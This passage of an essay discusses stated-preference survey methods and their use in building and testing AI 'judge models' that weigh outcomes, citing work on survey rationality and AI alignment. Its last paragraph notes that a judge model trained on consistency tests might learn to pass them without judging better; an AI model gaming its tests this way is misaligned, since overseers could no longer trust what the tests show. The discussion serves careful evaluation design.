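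Leamer and Lustig (2017), in *Inferences from stated preference surveys*, show that survey results depend heavily on the analyst's theory of how people answer. They reanalysed a large American survey on protecting whales, turtles and other threatened marine species, and allowed for some people following simple rules, such as always choosing the status quo or ignoring the cost. In a model with five such rules, only 23.4% of respondents appeared to weigh costs against benefits. Both this share and the estimated willingness to pay changed considerably when the researchers changed the list of rules. An analyst who keeps only the answers that look rational therefore partly determines the result by deciding which rules to include.

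The same could happen to a judge model. If a designer trained it until it passed every test in Alexander and Kling's study, it would learn that each improvement has a price and that richer families should pay more. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption behind such training. They argue that a rational agent need not have preferences that fit a single utility function, because some values may have no common measure. They propose that AI systems meet standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on these standards. Such a system could decline to rank two outcomes. An optimizer would then need a rule for such cases, and an obvious one is to leave the decision to people.

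Economists can reply that the theory is less restrictive than critics suppose. *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach*, a review of the field, reports that many results that once seemed to contradict economic theory now appear consistent with it, and that others also occur when people make real choices. This answers the charge that survey responses are irrational in ways that real choices are not, but it doesn't address Spash's complaint about what happens to people who reject the exercise.

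The tests differ in how much theory they assume. Some assume very little, such as that an adviser shouldn't value a clean-up below one of its parts when the client wants all of it, or that swapping the order of two options shouldn't change the verdict. These requirements apply whether the client is an economist, a monk or a conservationist. Requiring a particular response to income, or a price for every loss, assumes much more. A designer can insist on the first sort of test and let the people whose values are at stake decide whether to apply the second.

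Training a judge model on even the uncontroversial tests would weaken them as evidence, because the model might learn to pass them without getting better at judging anything else. The *Exxon Valdez* researchers could trust a second sample partly because the people in it had not seen the first survey. A judge model's designer can keep that advantage only by testing with questions that were not used to train either the judge or the optimizer.
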